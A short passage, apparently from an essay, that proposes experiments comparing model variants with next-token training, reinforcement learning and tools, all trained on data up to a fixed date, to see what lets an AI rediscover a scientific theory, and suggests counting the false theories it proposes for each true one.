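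To learn what produced a success, researchers could compare three versions of one model, all trained on data that ends at the same date. The first would have only next-token training. The second would also have reinforcement learning on problems that people had solved by that date, and the third would add tools for calculation. Each would get the same number of attempts. If the first version sometimes found the theory, next-token training would have been enough to make the discovery possible. If only the versions with reinforcement learning found it, that training would explain the success, at least in the sense of making the theory findable in a practical number of attempts.

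Researchers can run this kind of test without going back to 1911. Epoch's October test was similar, because its first two models had never seen the human method they were trying to match. Researchers could also test a model on many smaller discoveries made in the months after its training data ends, which would give a success rate instead of a single dramatic result. LeConte's calculation and the Wright brothers' belief both looked reasonable before 1903, so such a study should also include popular ideas from the period it covers that turned out to be wrong, and count how many false theories the model proposes for each true one.
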